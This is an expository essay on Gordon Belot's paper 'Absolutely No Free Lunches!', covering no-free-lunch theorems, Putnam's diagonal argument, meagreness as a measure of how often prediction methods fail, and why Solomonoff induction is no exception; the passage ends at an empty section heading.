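# Belot's "Absolutely No Free Lunches!": why no method of prediction learns every pattern

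## Two kinds of no-free-lunch theorem and the setting of Belot's paper

The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) is about learners who see an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and try to predict what comes next. Belot proved that every method of prediction fails in far more situations than it succeeds in, and that no method is best, because each one misses patterns that some other method learns. He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2020, and the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* then published it.

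The title refers to a family of results in machine learning theory. A no-free-lunch theorem shows, in some precise sense, that no single learning algorithm is good at every problem. There are two kinds of these theorems, which differ in what they assume and what they establish. Belot's results are of the less famous kind.

### Averages over all problems

The more famous kind of no-free-lunch theorem goes back to David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For example, any rule that guesses the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two is right on exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Each of the four possible opening pairs can be followed by a 0 or a 1, and the rule's guess is right for one and wrong for the other. "Repeat the last bit", "guess the opposite of the last bit" and "always guess 0" all score four.

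The rules still tie if they must guess all three bits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) count 128 possible rules for that task in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each rule makes no mistakes on one of the eight sequences, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last.

Wolpert's own theorems concern supervised learning, in which an algorithm sees some inputs with their correct labels and must then label new inputs. He scored algorithms only on inputs outside the training data, so that they got no credit for memorizing, and added up the scores over every possible way of labelling the inputs. For common measures of error, the total is the same for every algorithm. This has a consequence for cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms, which holds back part of the data and picks the algorithm that predicts that part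 best. Anti-cross-validation picks the algorithm that predicts it worst, and Wolpert's theorems imply that each method beats the other on equally many of the possible labellings.

All of this depends on treating the possible problems as equally weighty. Go back to the three-bit sequences and give 000 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. "Repeat the last bit" is right on 000, 111, 011 and 100, so it now succeeds with probability

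$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac23,$$

while "guess the opposite" succeeds with probability 1/3. The tie has gone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald press this point, drawing on earlier critics: under equal weights the next bit stays fifty-fifty however many bits one has seen, so the weighting itself amounts to an assumption that learning is impossible.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replied that it does not help just to insist that the real world is uneven, because the algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible weightings. In the three-bit case, moving the two large weights from 000 and 111 to 001 and 110 lowers the chance that "repeat the last bit" is right from 2/3 to 1/3. Every weighting that favours a rule has a mirror image that hurts it just as much. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already found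 this sort of reply inconclusive, since one can again ask why every weighting should count the same. Wolpert denies giving equal weights any special standing and describes the averaging as a mathematical tool. Taken that way, his theorems are correct counts, but they cannot be used to choose an algorithm without some reason to count all problems alike.

### Theorems without weights

The other kind of theorem avoids this dispute because it puts no weights on problems. Belot calls these results absolute, and Wolpert's relative to a measure.

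The best-known absolute theorem is in a textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Take any algorithm that learns to sort inputs into two classes from *m* labelled examples, where there are more than 2*m* possible inputs. Then there is a task, meaning a probability distribution over labelled inputs, on which the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of ending up with an error rate of 1/8 or more, although some labelling rule fits the task perfectly. A learner that always outputs that rule handles the task without error. (It is a cheap sort of rival, since it ignores the data and happens to be right. The theorem needs no more than that.)

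The proof takes 2*m* equally likely inputs. The learner sees at most *m* of them, so at least half remain unseen. For any unseen input, the possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both produce the same training data, so the learner predicts the same label for that input in both cases and is wrong in exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs, which gives an expected error of at least 1/4 overall. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and that labelling supplies the task. The average is used only to show that a bad task exists, so the conclusion does not depend on any assumption about how likely different tasks are. With *k* times as many inputs as examples, the bound on expected error rises to 1/2 − 1/(2*k*), which Ben David (2024) rounded to a coin toss in a lecture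 on the theorem. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take such results to show that, for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. They count Belot's theorems among these results. Belot's line of work descends from a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which constructs, for a given computable method of prediction, a computable sequence on which the method fails.

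On Wolpert's averages, a method can gain on some problems only by losing on others. Belot's results do not generalise those averages, and in his setting a method can often be improved so that it succeeds in new cases while still succeeding in all the old ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this makes some methods strictly better than others, contrary to the claim that "all algorithms are equivalent". However, Belot denies that such improvements ever lead to a best method.

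Belot also goes beyond the textbook theorem, which shows that each learner has at least one task it cannot learn from *m* examples, though it might succeed with more. Belot's learners have unlimited data, and he shows that they still fail in far more cases than they succeed.

### The prediction game

Nature, meaning whatever produces the data, reveals an infinite binary sequence one bit at a time. A learner predicts each bit from all the earlier ones, using either an extrapolator or a forecaster. An extrapolator is a rule that turns the bits seen so far into a definite guess, 0 or 1. "Always guess 1" is an extrapolator. A forecaster is a rule that turns the bits seen so far into a probability that the next bit is 1, and this probability is never exactly 0 or 1. An old example is the rule that sets the probability to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* bits, of which *k* were 1s.

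An extrapolator tries to predict the bits of a fixed sequence. A forecaster tries to get the probabilities right when Nature draws the data from a source, which is a probability distribution over infinite sequences. For example, Nature might toss a coin of unknown bias, or let each toss depend on the one before. In both forms of the game, only the long run matters. On the simplest standard, an extrapolator succeeds on a sequence if all its guesses are correct after some point, however late.

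Belot studies the game under three assumptions about computability. A method or a sequence is computable if a program that always halts can calculate its values, and a source is computable if such a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

- Neither side faces any limit. The learner may use any rule at all, and Nature any sequence or source.
- The learner must be computable, but the data need not be. It is plausible that every learner one could build or meet is computable, while nobody knows whether the same holds of the world's data.
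- Learner and data must both be computable, so that Nature may use only patterns that some program could generate.

The last assumption gives the learner its best chance, and theorems about unrestricted data do not settle whether a learner can succeed under it. Computable sequences are such a small part of all sequences that those theorems leave open whether a program could learn every computable sequence while failing on almost all others. Such a program would deserve to be called a universal learner, so Belot has to rule it out separately.

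Under each assumption, Belot proves that failure is far more common than success and that no method is best. He uses two constructions to prove the second claim. The first builds a method's "evil twin", which never succeeds on the same data as the original. The second, which gives a "better-but-no-best" result, takes any method and builds another that succeeds wherever the first does and also on some data where the first fails. Belot has evil twins for every standard of success he considers, and better-but-no-best results for some of them.

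### Three yardsticks for "far more common"

A method succeeds in infinitely many cases and fails in infinitely many, and without weights there are no probabilities to compare. Belot therefore uses three other ways to define when one infinite set is small compared with another.

The simplest is counting. A set is countable if one can arrange its members in a list. The sequences that end in all 1s form a countable set, because the finite string before the unbroken run of 1s determines each sequence, and one can list the finite strings. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list contains all binary sequences. By the simplest standard, "always guess 1" succeeds on exactly the sequences that end in all 1s, so it succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

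Counting does not always distinguish small sets of sequences from large ones. The sequences with a 1 at every even-numbered place seem very special, yet there are uncountably many of them, because the odd-numbered places are free. There are also uncountably many sequences that break the pattern. Belot meets sets like this when he relaxes the standard of success, so he turns to topology, where a small set is called meagre.

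A game that Stanisław Mazur proposed and Stefan Banach analysed gives a concrete way to understand meagre sets. Given a set *S* of infinite sequences of bits, two players take turns extending a finite string, each adding one or more bits. If they continue forever, they produce an infinite sequence. The first player wins if that sequence is in *S*, and the second wins if it is not. The set *S* is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that wins whatever the first player does.

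Let *S* be the set of sequences that are all 1s from some point on. The second player adds a 0 at every turn. However many 1s the first player writes in between, the finished sequence contains infinitely many 0s and so lies outside *S*. *S* is therefore meagre. The set of sequences with a 1 at every even-numbered place is also meagre, even though it is uncountable, because the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it with a single move that puts a 0 at an even-numbered place.

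By the usual definition, a set is meagre if it is a countable union of pieces, each of which one can avoid by suitably extending any finite string. For the sequences that end in all 1s, let the *n*th piece contain those with no 0 after place *n*. One can extend any string past place *n* and add a 0, and then no continuation falls in that piece. For any meagre set, the second player can win by avoiding the first piece on the first turn, the second piece on the second turn, and so on. A countable union of meagre sets is therefore also meagre. The set of all sequences is not meagre, because the second player cannot avoid it. Hence a set and its complement can never both be meagre, and if a method's successes form a meagre set, failure is the normal case in a topological sense, which need not agree with probability.

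Neither yardstick works when the data must be computable. Programs are finite texts that can be listed, so there are only countably many computable sequences. The computable sequences on which a learner succeeds therefore form a countable set, as do those on which it fails. Both sets are also meagre, because the second player can take a list of the computable sequences and make the string disagree with the *n*th of them on turn *n*. No subtler topological comparison separates the two sets either, because each contains a sequence beginning with any given finite string, and by a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński any two countable sets with that property have the same topological structure.

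Belot's remedy is a notion that the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn introduced in 1973. A set of computable sequences is effectively meagre if a program can show that it is meagre by computing the extensions that avoid each piece. In the game, this means that the second player has a computable winning strategy. The strategy "add a 0" is computable, so the computable sequences that end in all 1s are effectively meagre. Disagreeing with every computable sequence in turn is not a computable strategy, because no program can list all and only the computable sequences.

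No computable strategy lets the second player avoid the full set of computable sequences. Suppose the second player follows such a strategy and the first player adds a 0 at every turn. A program can simulate both players, so the sequence they produce is computable and the second player loses. The set of computable sequences is therefore not effectively meagre, which restores the contrast between small and large that was missing in ordinary topology. Belot extends both kinds of meagreness to sources, where a move in the game narrows the probabilities of finite strings instead of fixing bits.

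## Guessing the next bit

The majority rule is a simple extrapolator. It guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. When the data are mostly 1s, it soon settles on guessing 1 and is mostly right. But on the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., every guess it makes is wrong.

Before any data arrive, the counts of 0s and 1s are tied, so the majority rule guesses 0. Let the first bit be 1. The rule now guesses 1, so let the second bit be 0. The counts are then tied again, and the same two steps repeat forever. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and the rule guesses every bit wrong.

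### Putnam's diagonal construction

For any extrapolator, we can build a sequence that defeats it in the same way, by making each bit the opposite of what it guesses from the earlier bits. If the extrapolator is computable, so is the sequence. To find the 1,000th bit, a program works out the first 999 in this way, runs the extrapolator on them and reverses its guess. So no computable extrapolator learns every computable sequence.

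Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Such a definition would give a probability for each new observation. Putnam required that if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the pattern continues should eventually rise above one half and stay there. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains why a computable formula must fail this test. We can compute the formula's probability that the next object has some property, then let the object lack the property if that probability is above one half and have it otherwise. The formula then never gives the true continuation a probability above one half.

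One of Putnam's examples of a pattern that a good method should detect was that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he would consider only laws on which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. The majority rule fails even under this restriction, because it fails on 101010…, where each bit depends only on the previous one. Carnap's reply is stronger as a defense of cleverer rules, since the sequences that defeat them can be much more complicated. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number pattern, so any adequate account of those methods had to allow for it.

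### How many sequences a rule can learn

For each prediction rule, Putnam's construction gives one sequence that the rule fails to learn. Belot asks how the sequences a rule fails to learn compare with those it learns. The paper starts with next-value learning, in which a rule succeeds on a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

The majority rule learns exactly the sequences that eventually become all 0s or all 1s. In such a sequence, the repeated bit comes to outnumber the other, and from then on the rule is always right. It learns no other sequences because once its guesses are always right, each new bit adds to the lead of the more common bit, so the guess never changes.

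Given any rule and any finite string of bits, we can build an infinite sequence by repeatedly appending the rule's next guess. The rule learns this sequence because every guess after the starting string is correct. Every sequence that the rule learns arises in this way. If the rule makes its last error on some sequence at bit 50, for example, we can rebuild the whole sequence from its first 50 bits by appending the rule's guesses. There are only countably many finite strings, so the rule learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

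If a rule is computable, so is every sequence built from its guesses. No program can therefore learn an uncomputable sequence by this standard. Even all programs together learn only countably many sequences.

The argument also shows that next-value learning is demanding, because a rule that has made its last error has in effect identified the entire sequence. A learner cannot tell from the data whether a rule has made its last error. For example, after 1,000 zeros the majority rule has made no errors, but if the rest of the sequence is all 1s, it will make 1,001 errors before it predicts every remaining value correctly.

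### Rivals and improvements

A rule's evil twin always makes the opposite guess. The twin of the majority rule guesses the rarer bit, or 1 if there is a tie, and it predicts 101010… perfectly. If a rule is right about every bit of a sequence from some point on, its twin is wrong about every bit from that point on, so the two never learn the same sequence. The twin still learns some sequences, because every rule learns the ones that its own guesses generate. So every rule fails to learn some sequence that another rule learns.

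A defender of the majority rule might not mind losing the sequences that such a perverse rule learns. The better-but-no-best construction is harder to dismiss, since it improves a rule at no cost to its existing successes. It takes the old rule and a list of new sequences to be learned, and combines two ways of guessing:

- Follow the old rule.
- Find the first sequence on the list that agrees with all the data so far, and guess its next bit. (After *n* bits, look only at the first *n* sequences, and fall back on the old rule if none of them fits.)

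The new rule begins with the first way of guessing and switches to the other after every error.

Suppose the new rule fails on some sequence. It then makes infinitely many errors and switches infinitely often, so each way of guessing is wrong infinitely often. But if the old rule learns the sequence, the first way is wrong only finitely often. If the sequence is on the list, the second way is wrong only finitely often, because the data eventually rule out every different sequence earlier on the list. The new rule therefore learns every sequence the old rule learns and every sequence on the list.

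For example, let the old rule be the majority rule and let the list contain only 101010…. On that sequence, the new rule gets the first bit wrong, then uses the list and makes no more errors. On 1111…, it gets the first two bits wrong and follows the majority rule from then on. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence on which the new rule fails, 11001010…, where the alternation starts after 1100. Adding this sequence to the list gives a rule that can learn it but fails on another sequence.

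Putnam had drawn this conclusion in 1963, when he said that for any learning machine one could build another that learns everything the first can "and more besides". In Belot's version, the new method learns everything the first can plus a list of other sequences, all added at once.

The improved rule is computable only if its list is computable, meaning that a single program can produce any bit of any sequence on the list. Such a program could list all the sequences that obey laws of Carnap's kind that involve no chance, so a single computable rule can learn them all. No such program can list all the computable sequences, because flipping the first bit of the first sequence on its list, the second bit of the second, and so on gives a computable sequence that is not on the list. Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in the early 1970s that a computable rule can learn a set of sequences exactly when some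 computable list contains them all. An uncomputable rule can use an uncomputable list, and some uncomputable rule learns every computable sequence.

Putnam himself thought scientists could avoid his argument by using the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data. This resembles guessing from a list, and it learns any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg objects that once one fixes a computable procedure for proposing hypotheses, the construction applies to this method too, as it does to Carnap's formulas.

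### Allowing errors that become rare

Next-value learning is a strict standard. Take a sequence with 0s at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. A method that always guesses 1 makes only six errors in the first million bits, yet it fails because it never stops making errors. Weak next-value learning allows infinitely many errors, as long as their share of all guesses tends to zero.

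By this standard, a rule can succeed on uncountably many sequences. For example, "always guess 1" weakly learns any sequence that has 1s everywhere except possibly at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. There are uncountably many such sequences because the bits at those positions can be chosen freely. The majority rule weakly learns them all too, with perhaps one more error at the start. For any other rule, one can leave the same positions free and fill the rest with the rule's own guesses. Every rule also fails on uncountably many sequences, since one can instead fill the rest with the opposite of each guess.

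The free bits may form an uncomputable sequence, so a computable rule can now succeed on uncomputable data. In this example the data still agree with a computable sequence, 1111…, almost everywhere. Belot shows that weak learning is possible even without such agreement. One example is built by writing the first bit of an uncomputable sequence twice, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. The rule "repeat the last bit" makes at most one error in each block of repeated bits, so its share of errors tends to zero. Yet every computable sequence disagrees with the new sequence in a share of places that does not tend to zero. If the share did tend to zero for some computable sequence, a majority vote within each of its corresponding blocks would recover the original bits, with finitely many exceptions, and the original sequence would be computable.

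Counting no longer separates success from failure, so Belot turns to topology. In the game that defines meagre sets, the second player now tries to avoid all the sequences that a given rule weakly learns. When the string has *n* bits, the second player adds *n* more, each the opposite of what the rule guesses at that point. For example, against the majority rule, the second player answers 1111 with 0000. After each of the second player's turns, at least half of the rule's guesses so far have been wrong. This happens infinitely often, so the share of errors cannot tend to zero, and the second player wins.

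To use the usual definition, call a moment bad if at least half of the guesses up to then were wrong. Let the *k*th piece contain the sequences with fewer than *k* bad moments. Any string of *n* bits can be extended to avoid that piece by adding *n* bits that the rule guesses wrongly and then *k* more such bits, each of which produces another bad moment. Every sequence that the rule weakly learns lies in one of these pieces, so these sequences form a meagre set. There are only countably many programs, so the sequences that at least one program weakly learns also form a meagre set.

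The same argument works for much lower standards. Suppose that a rule counts as successful if, in the long run, at least 1% of its guesses are right. The second player need only add 100 wrongly guessed bits for every bit already there, and the successes are meagre again. Topology and probability disagree sharply here. If a fair coin produces the data, any rule will, with probability one, be right about half the time and so meet the 1% standard. Someone who considers coin-toss sequences typical will therefore call success normal, and meagreness gives them no reason to change their mind. There is no such conflict for weak next-value learning, because a rule that is right half the time fails that standard too.

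Evil twins carry over to weak learning, because if a rule's share of errors tends to zero, its twin's share tends to one. The switching construction also carries over, because the new rule's errors alternate between its two ways of guessing. It therefore makes at most one more than twice as many errors as the old rule, so if the old rule's share of errors tends to zero, the new rule's share does too. Belot gives a more economical construction, which uses only the first log₂ *n* sequences on the list after *n* bits. Each wrong guess from the list permanently eliminates a sequence, so the list causes at most 20 extra errors in the first 2²⁰ bits, about a million.

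### Computable rules and computable data

Suppose now that both the rule and the data must be computable. Evil twins and improvements still exist, because both constructions turn computable rules into computable rules and Putnam's construction supplies a computable sequence for the list. Comparing the set of successes with the set of failures is harder, because neither counting nor ordinary topology distinguishes them once the data are computable.

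Weak learning still has an advantage over next-value learning in this setting. "Always guess 1" weakly learns every computable sequence in which the share of 0s tends to zero, but no computable rule next-value learns them all. A rule that did would have to guess 1 after any string followed by enough 1s, because that string followed by 1s forever is one of these sequences. We can therefore build a sequence by writing 1s until the run is more than twice as long as the last one and the rule guesses 1, then writing a 0, and repeating. This sequence is computable and its share of 0s tends to zero, but the rule guesses wrong at every one of its infinitely many 0s.

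Even with this advantage, a computable rule succeeds on only a small set of computable sequences. The second player's strategy in the last section was to run the rule and write down the opposite of its guess. If the rule is computable, so is the strategy, which makes the set of sequences on which the rule succeeds effectively meagre. The set of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, so the set of computable sequences on which the rule fails cannot be effectively meagre either. Lance Fortnow and six co-authors published this result for next-value learning in 1998, and Belot extended it to weak learning.

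### Predictors that sometimes give no answer

The second player's strategy relies on the rule always giving an answer, as every extrapolator must. Programs that run for ever on some inputs don't count as extrapolators, and they can learn much more.

Every program can be given a number. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with *k* 1s and a 0, and program number *k* generates the whole sequence. There are many such sequences because, by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number. Any computable sequence can be made self-describing by changing finitely many of its bits, so self-describing sequences can be as complicated as any computable sequence.

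Self-describing sequences are nevertheless easy to predict. One method guesses 1 until the first 0 appears, counts the 1s before it, and then runs the program whose number is that count to find each next bit. It makes at most one error on any such sequence. On other data it may never produce a prediction, because the program it runs may never halt.

No computable strategy lets the second player avoid the self-describing sequences. Suppose the second player follows a computable strategy, and the first player opens with *k* 1s and a 0, then adds a single 0 on every later turn. Each *k* produces a different sequence, and one program can generate them all. By Kleene's theorem, program *k* generates the *k*th of these sequences for some *k*. That sequence is self-describing, so the first player wins by choosing that *k*. The set of self-describing sequences is therefore not effectively meagre,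 and no computable extrapolator learns all of it, even weakly.

A deadline would force the predictor to answer. For example, after *n* bits of data, it could guess 0 if the program has not produced a bit within 2ⁿ steps. This would make the predictor an extrapolator, but it would then not learn, even weakly, some self-describing sequences whose programs are too slow for the deadline.

Belot (2025), in *Mechanical Turkeys*, discusses a more striking predictor, which Karlis Podnieks found in 1975. After *n* bits, it runs roughly the first log₂ *n* programs side by side until one reproduces all the data and gives a next bit, then guesses that bit. If program *N* generates the data, the predictor always finds an answer once it has seen about 2ᴺ bits. Each program can cause at most one wrong guess, so the predictor makes at most about log₂ *n* wrong guesses in the first *n* bits. It therefore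 weakly learns every computable sequence. By this standard, it is a best method for computable data, and no extrapolator can be one. It also does not need the data to reveal the number of the program that generates them.

No predictor of this kind next-value learns every computable sequence. If one did, the second player could start from any string, search for an extension on which the predictor gives an answer, play that extension and add the opposite of the answer. The search would always succeed, because every string begins some computable sequence and the predictor must eventually answer on every such sequence. The second player would then have a computable way to avoid all computable sequences, which is impossible. The same strategy does not work against the self-describing sequences, because some strings do not begin any of them, so the search from those strings may never end.

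When the data are unrestricted, a predictor can next-value learn only countably many sequences, even if it is allowed not to answer. Weakening the standard of success raises that number. When the data are computable, an extrapolator's successes remain effectively meagre even under the weaker standard, and only a predictor that is allowed not to answer can get past that limit.

| Setting | Next-value learning | Weak next-value learning |
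|---|---|---|
| Any extrapolator, any sequence | Countably many successes, uncountably many failures | Uncountably many of each; successes meagre |
| Computable extrapolator, any sequence | The same, and every success is a computable sequence | The same, and some successes are uncomputable sequences |
| Computable extrapolator, computable sequences | Countably many of each; successes effectively meagre | Countably many of each; successes effectively meagre |
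| Program that may not answer, computable sequences | Successes need not be effectively meagre, but never include every sequence | Some program succeeds on every sequence |

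## Forecasting probabilities, and why Solomonoff induction is no exception

Every extrapolator is wrong about half the time when it predicts the tosses of a fair coin. Yet the tosses follow a law that a learner can discover from data, namely that each bit has a probability of 1/2 of being 1. The learner can state this law only by giving probabilities, so Belot turns from extrapolators to forecasters.

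Nature now chooses a source instead of a single sequence. A source is like a set of biased coins with a rule that determines which coin to toss next, given the bits so far. If each coin tossed always lands the same way up, the source produces one fixed sequence, so the old game is a special case of the new one.

A forecaster next-chance learns a source if, with probability one, the gap between its forecast for the next bit and the true probability tends to zero. Strong next-chance learning requires the gap to tend to zero for all events at once, including events that concern the whole infinite future. Weak next-chance learning allows infinitely many badly wrong forecasts, as long as their share of all forecasts tends to zero.

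### Laplace's rule

*On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) traces the forecasting problem to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the Sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day for 5,000 years. Laplace's rule, met earlier, gives the next bit a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being 1 after *k* 1s in *n* bits. After three 1s in four bits, the forecast is 4/6, or 2/3. As the data grow, the added 1 and 2 matter less and the forecast approaches the share of 1s. If every bit comes from the same coin, that share approaches the coin's bias, so Laplace's rule learns every fixed bias.

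Laplace's rule does not learn any bias strictly between 0 and 1 in the strong sense. Suppose the coin lands 1 with probability 0.7. Then, with probability one, the share of 1s tends to exactly 0.7. But Laplace's rule is equivalent to spreading belief evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, so it gives probability zero to any exact limit, including 0.7, and no amount of data can change that.

On 101010…, Laplace's rule fails even weakly. Its forecasts settle near 1/2, while the true probabilities alternate between 1 and 0.

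### Why failure is still the normal case

Every forecaster learns uncountably many sources, even in the strong sense. To build one, choose the probabilities of the first few bits freely and copy the forecaster from then on. Every forecaster also fails on uncountably many sources, so counting cannot separate success from failure. Belot's main theorem about forecasting uses topology instead: the sources that a given forecaster learns, even weakly, form a meagre set. (A sentence in the paper's introduction has successes and failures the wrong way round.)

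In the version of the game for sources, the second player looks up the forecast after each string of a given length and makes the source give a probability of about 9/10 to the bit that the forecaster rates less likely. The forecast for that bit is at most 1/2, so it is off by more than 1/5. Because this holds after every string of that length, the error occurs whatever data the source produces.

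If the players have dealt with strings of *n* bits so far, the second player does this for more than *n* further bits. By then, more than half of all the forecasts are off by at least 1/5. The same thing happens on every later turn, so the share of bad forecasts cannot tend to zero and the second player wins. Noguchi proved in 2015 that the strongly learned sources are meagre and, as Belot reads him, conjectured that the plainly learned ones need not be. The theorem shows that the plainly learned sources are meagre too.

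Two results follow for computable forecasters, as they did for extrapolators. The set of sources that at least one computable forecaster weakly learns is meagre, and for any given computable forecaster, the set of computable sources it weakly learns is effectively meagre.

### Twins and mixtures

An extrapolator's evil twin reverses every guess. For a forecaster, Belot's twin gives a probability of 9/10 to whichever bit the original rates less likely, or to 0 if there is a tie. After three 1s in four bits, for example, Laplace's rule gives 1 a probability of 2/3 and its twin gives it 1/10. Just reversing the forecast, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3, would not be enough, because Laplace's rule and its reversal would both learn a fair coin.

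The original gives the twin's favoured bit at most 1/2, so the two forecasts always differ by at least 2/5. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of them misses it by 1/5 or more. If both forecasters weakly learned the same source, both would be close to the truth at almost all late moments, which is impossible. (A program cannot always detect an exact tie between two probabilities, but it can work with close approximations and lose only a sliver of the 2/5.)

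Better-but-no-best results are harder to get. Belot proves one only for strong learning, using a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It says that a forecaster strongly learns a source if it gives positive probability to every event to which the source gives positive probability. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky later proved the converse, so this condition exactly describes strong learning. To improve a forecaster *μ*, take a list of new sources *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … and form the mixture

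$$\mu^*=\tfrac12\,\mu+\tfrac12\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\lambda_k .$$

Any event that is possible under *μ* or under one of the new sources on the list is also possible under the mixture *μ*\*. The mixture therefore strongly learns every source that *μ* strongly learns and every source on the list. It is computable if *μ* and the list are.

A mixture can fail at plain next-chance learning even when one of its components succeeds. Suppose the data are all 1s, which Laplace's rule learns. Mix that rule half and half with a second method that gives a 1 probability 1 everywhere except at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives 1/2. A mixture weights each component in proportion to the probability it gave to the data so far. Before position 1,000, Laplace's rule has given the data a probability of 1/1,000, because each of its forecasts was below 1 and these multiply together. The second method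 has given them 1/4, so it has 250 times the weight, and the mixture's forecast for position 1,000 is about 0.50. The forecast is also about 0.50 at position 10,000 and at every later power of ten, so the forecasts never converge.

The bad forecasts become rare, so the mixture still learns the source weakly. Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that mixing always preserves weak learning, and Ryabko and Hutter showed that it does not always preserve plain learning. For both kinds of learning, Belot relies on evil twins alone to show that no forecaster is best.

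### A mixture that learns every computable source

Ray Solomonoff proposed a forecaster in 1964 that seems to contradict all this. The computable sources are countable, so one can in principle list them as *μ*₁, *μ*₂, …, give each a positive weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and mix them:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)\quad\text{for every string } x .$$

The inequality means that the mixture dominates each source on the list. If a source has weight 1/1,024, the mixture gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability the source gives it. Any event that has positive probability under the source therefore has positive probability under the mixture, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and the mixture strongly learns every computable source.

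Dominance also limits how much worse the mixture's forecasts can be than those of any source in it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, scores a forecast by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that occurs. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of source *i*'s forecasts by at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ. For a source with weight 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, however long the sequence.

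Belot's theorem about computable forecasters does not apply to this mixture because the mixture is not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof for a closely related mixture that also works here. If a program could compute the forecasts, Putnam's construction would yield a computable sequence on which the mixture never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2. The mixture would then give the first *t* bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the source that produces this sequence with certainty is on the list with some weight *w*, so by dominance that probability can never fall below *w*. If *w* is 1/1,024, these bounds contradict each other once *t* reaches 11.

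The theorem about arbitrary forecasters applies to the mixture too. If any source is allowed, the mixture learns only a meagre set of sources and, like any other forecaster, has an evil twin. The computable sources form a countable and meagre set, so a forecaster can learn all of them and still fail on nearly every source, in the topological sense.

One might answer that people can use only computable forecasters, and that it is enough to do about as well as any of those. By the bound on log loss, the mixture does so on every sequence, whether or not Nature is computable. But Sterkenburg points out that the mixture is itself uncomputable, so by the defence's own premise people cannot use it.

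### The Solomonoff–Levin escape

The mixture is uncomputable because no program can list all and only the computable sources. Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the list. Similarly, a program can list all programs, including those that run for ever, even though it cannot list exactly those that always halt.

The enlarged list contains semi-measures, for which the probabilities of *x*0 and *x*1 may add up to less than that of *x*, because a program may print *x* and then nothing more. The semi-measures on the list are also semi-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their values with estimates that never go down. Because a program can list them all, a suitable mixture of them is itself semi-computable. This mixture is therefore on the list, and it dominates every other member.

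A standard way to define such a member is to feed a universal machine, which can run any program, with random bits:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers the shortest inputs *p* that make the machine print something beginning with *x*, leaving out any input that merely extends another. A program can approximate *M*(*x*) by running all inputs side by side and adding 2 to the power −|*p*| whenever one of them has printed *x*.

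Since *M* dominates every computable source, it learns them all, which Belot calls a "stunning result". But a forecast is the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), which can fall even as the estimates of both terms rise. If those estimates are first 0.10 and 0.15, and later 0.12 and 0.30, the estimated forecast drops from 0.67 to 0.40. Leike and Hutter proved that *M* is semi-computable but that its forecasts are only limit-computable. The estimated forecasts eventually converge to the true one, but nobody can tell from them how close they are at any point.

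Sterkenburg has a shorter proof that the forecasts are not semi-computable. Suppose a program could approximate them from below. We use it to approximate, side by side, the forecasts for another 1 after one 1, after two 1s, after three, and so on, until one estimate exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because 1111… is computable and *M* learns it. We write down the run of 1s that gave this estimate, followed by a 0. We then search in the same way for a further run of 1s after which the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2, write down that run and another 0, and continue forever.

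The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and the forecast for a 1 was above 1/2 before each of them. The forecasts therefore do not converge on the sequence, which contradicts the fact that *M* learns every computable sequence. The estimates must never go down, because otherwise an estimate above 1/2 would not guarantee a forecast above 1/2. The argument does not use the definition of *M*, so it rules out every forecaster whose forecasts a program can approximate from below, including those that sometimes fail to give a complete answer.

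A user of *M* eventually has to stop approximating and announce a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, which must fail on some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, the fact that *M* is approximable is little help. Admitting all limit-computable forecasters and looking for a best one among them doesn't help either. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's construction works there too, given an oracle that identifies which programs halt, and that similar arguments rule out a best forecaster at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

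### Reflective oracles

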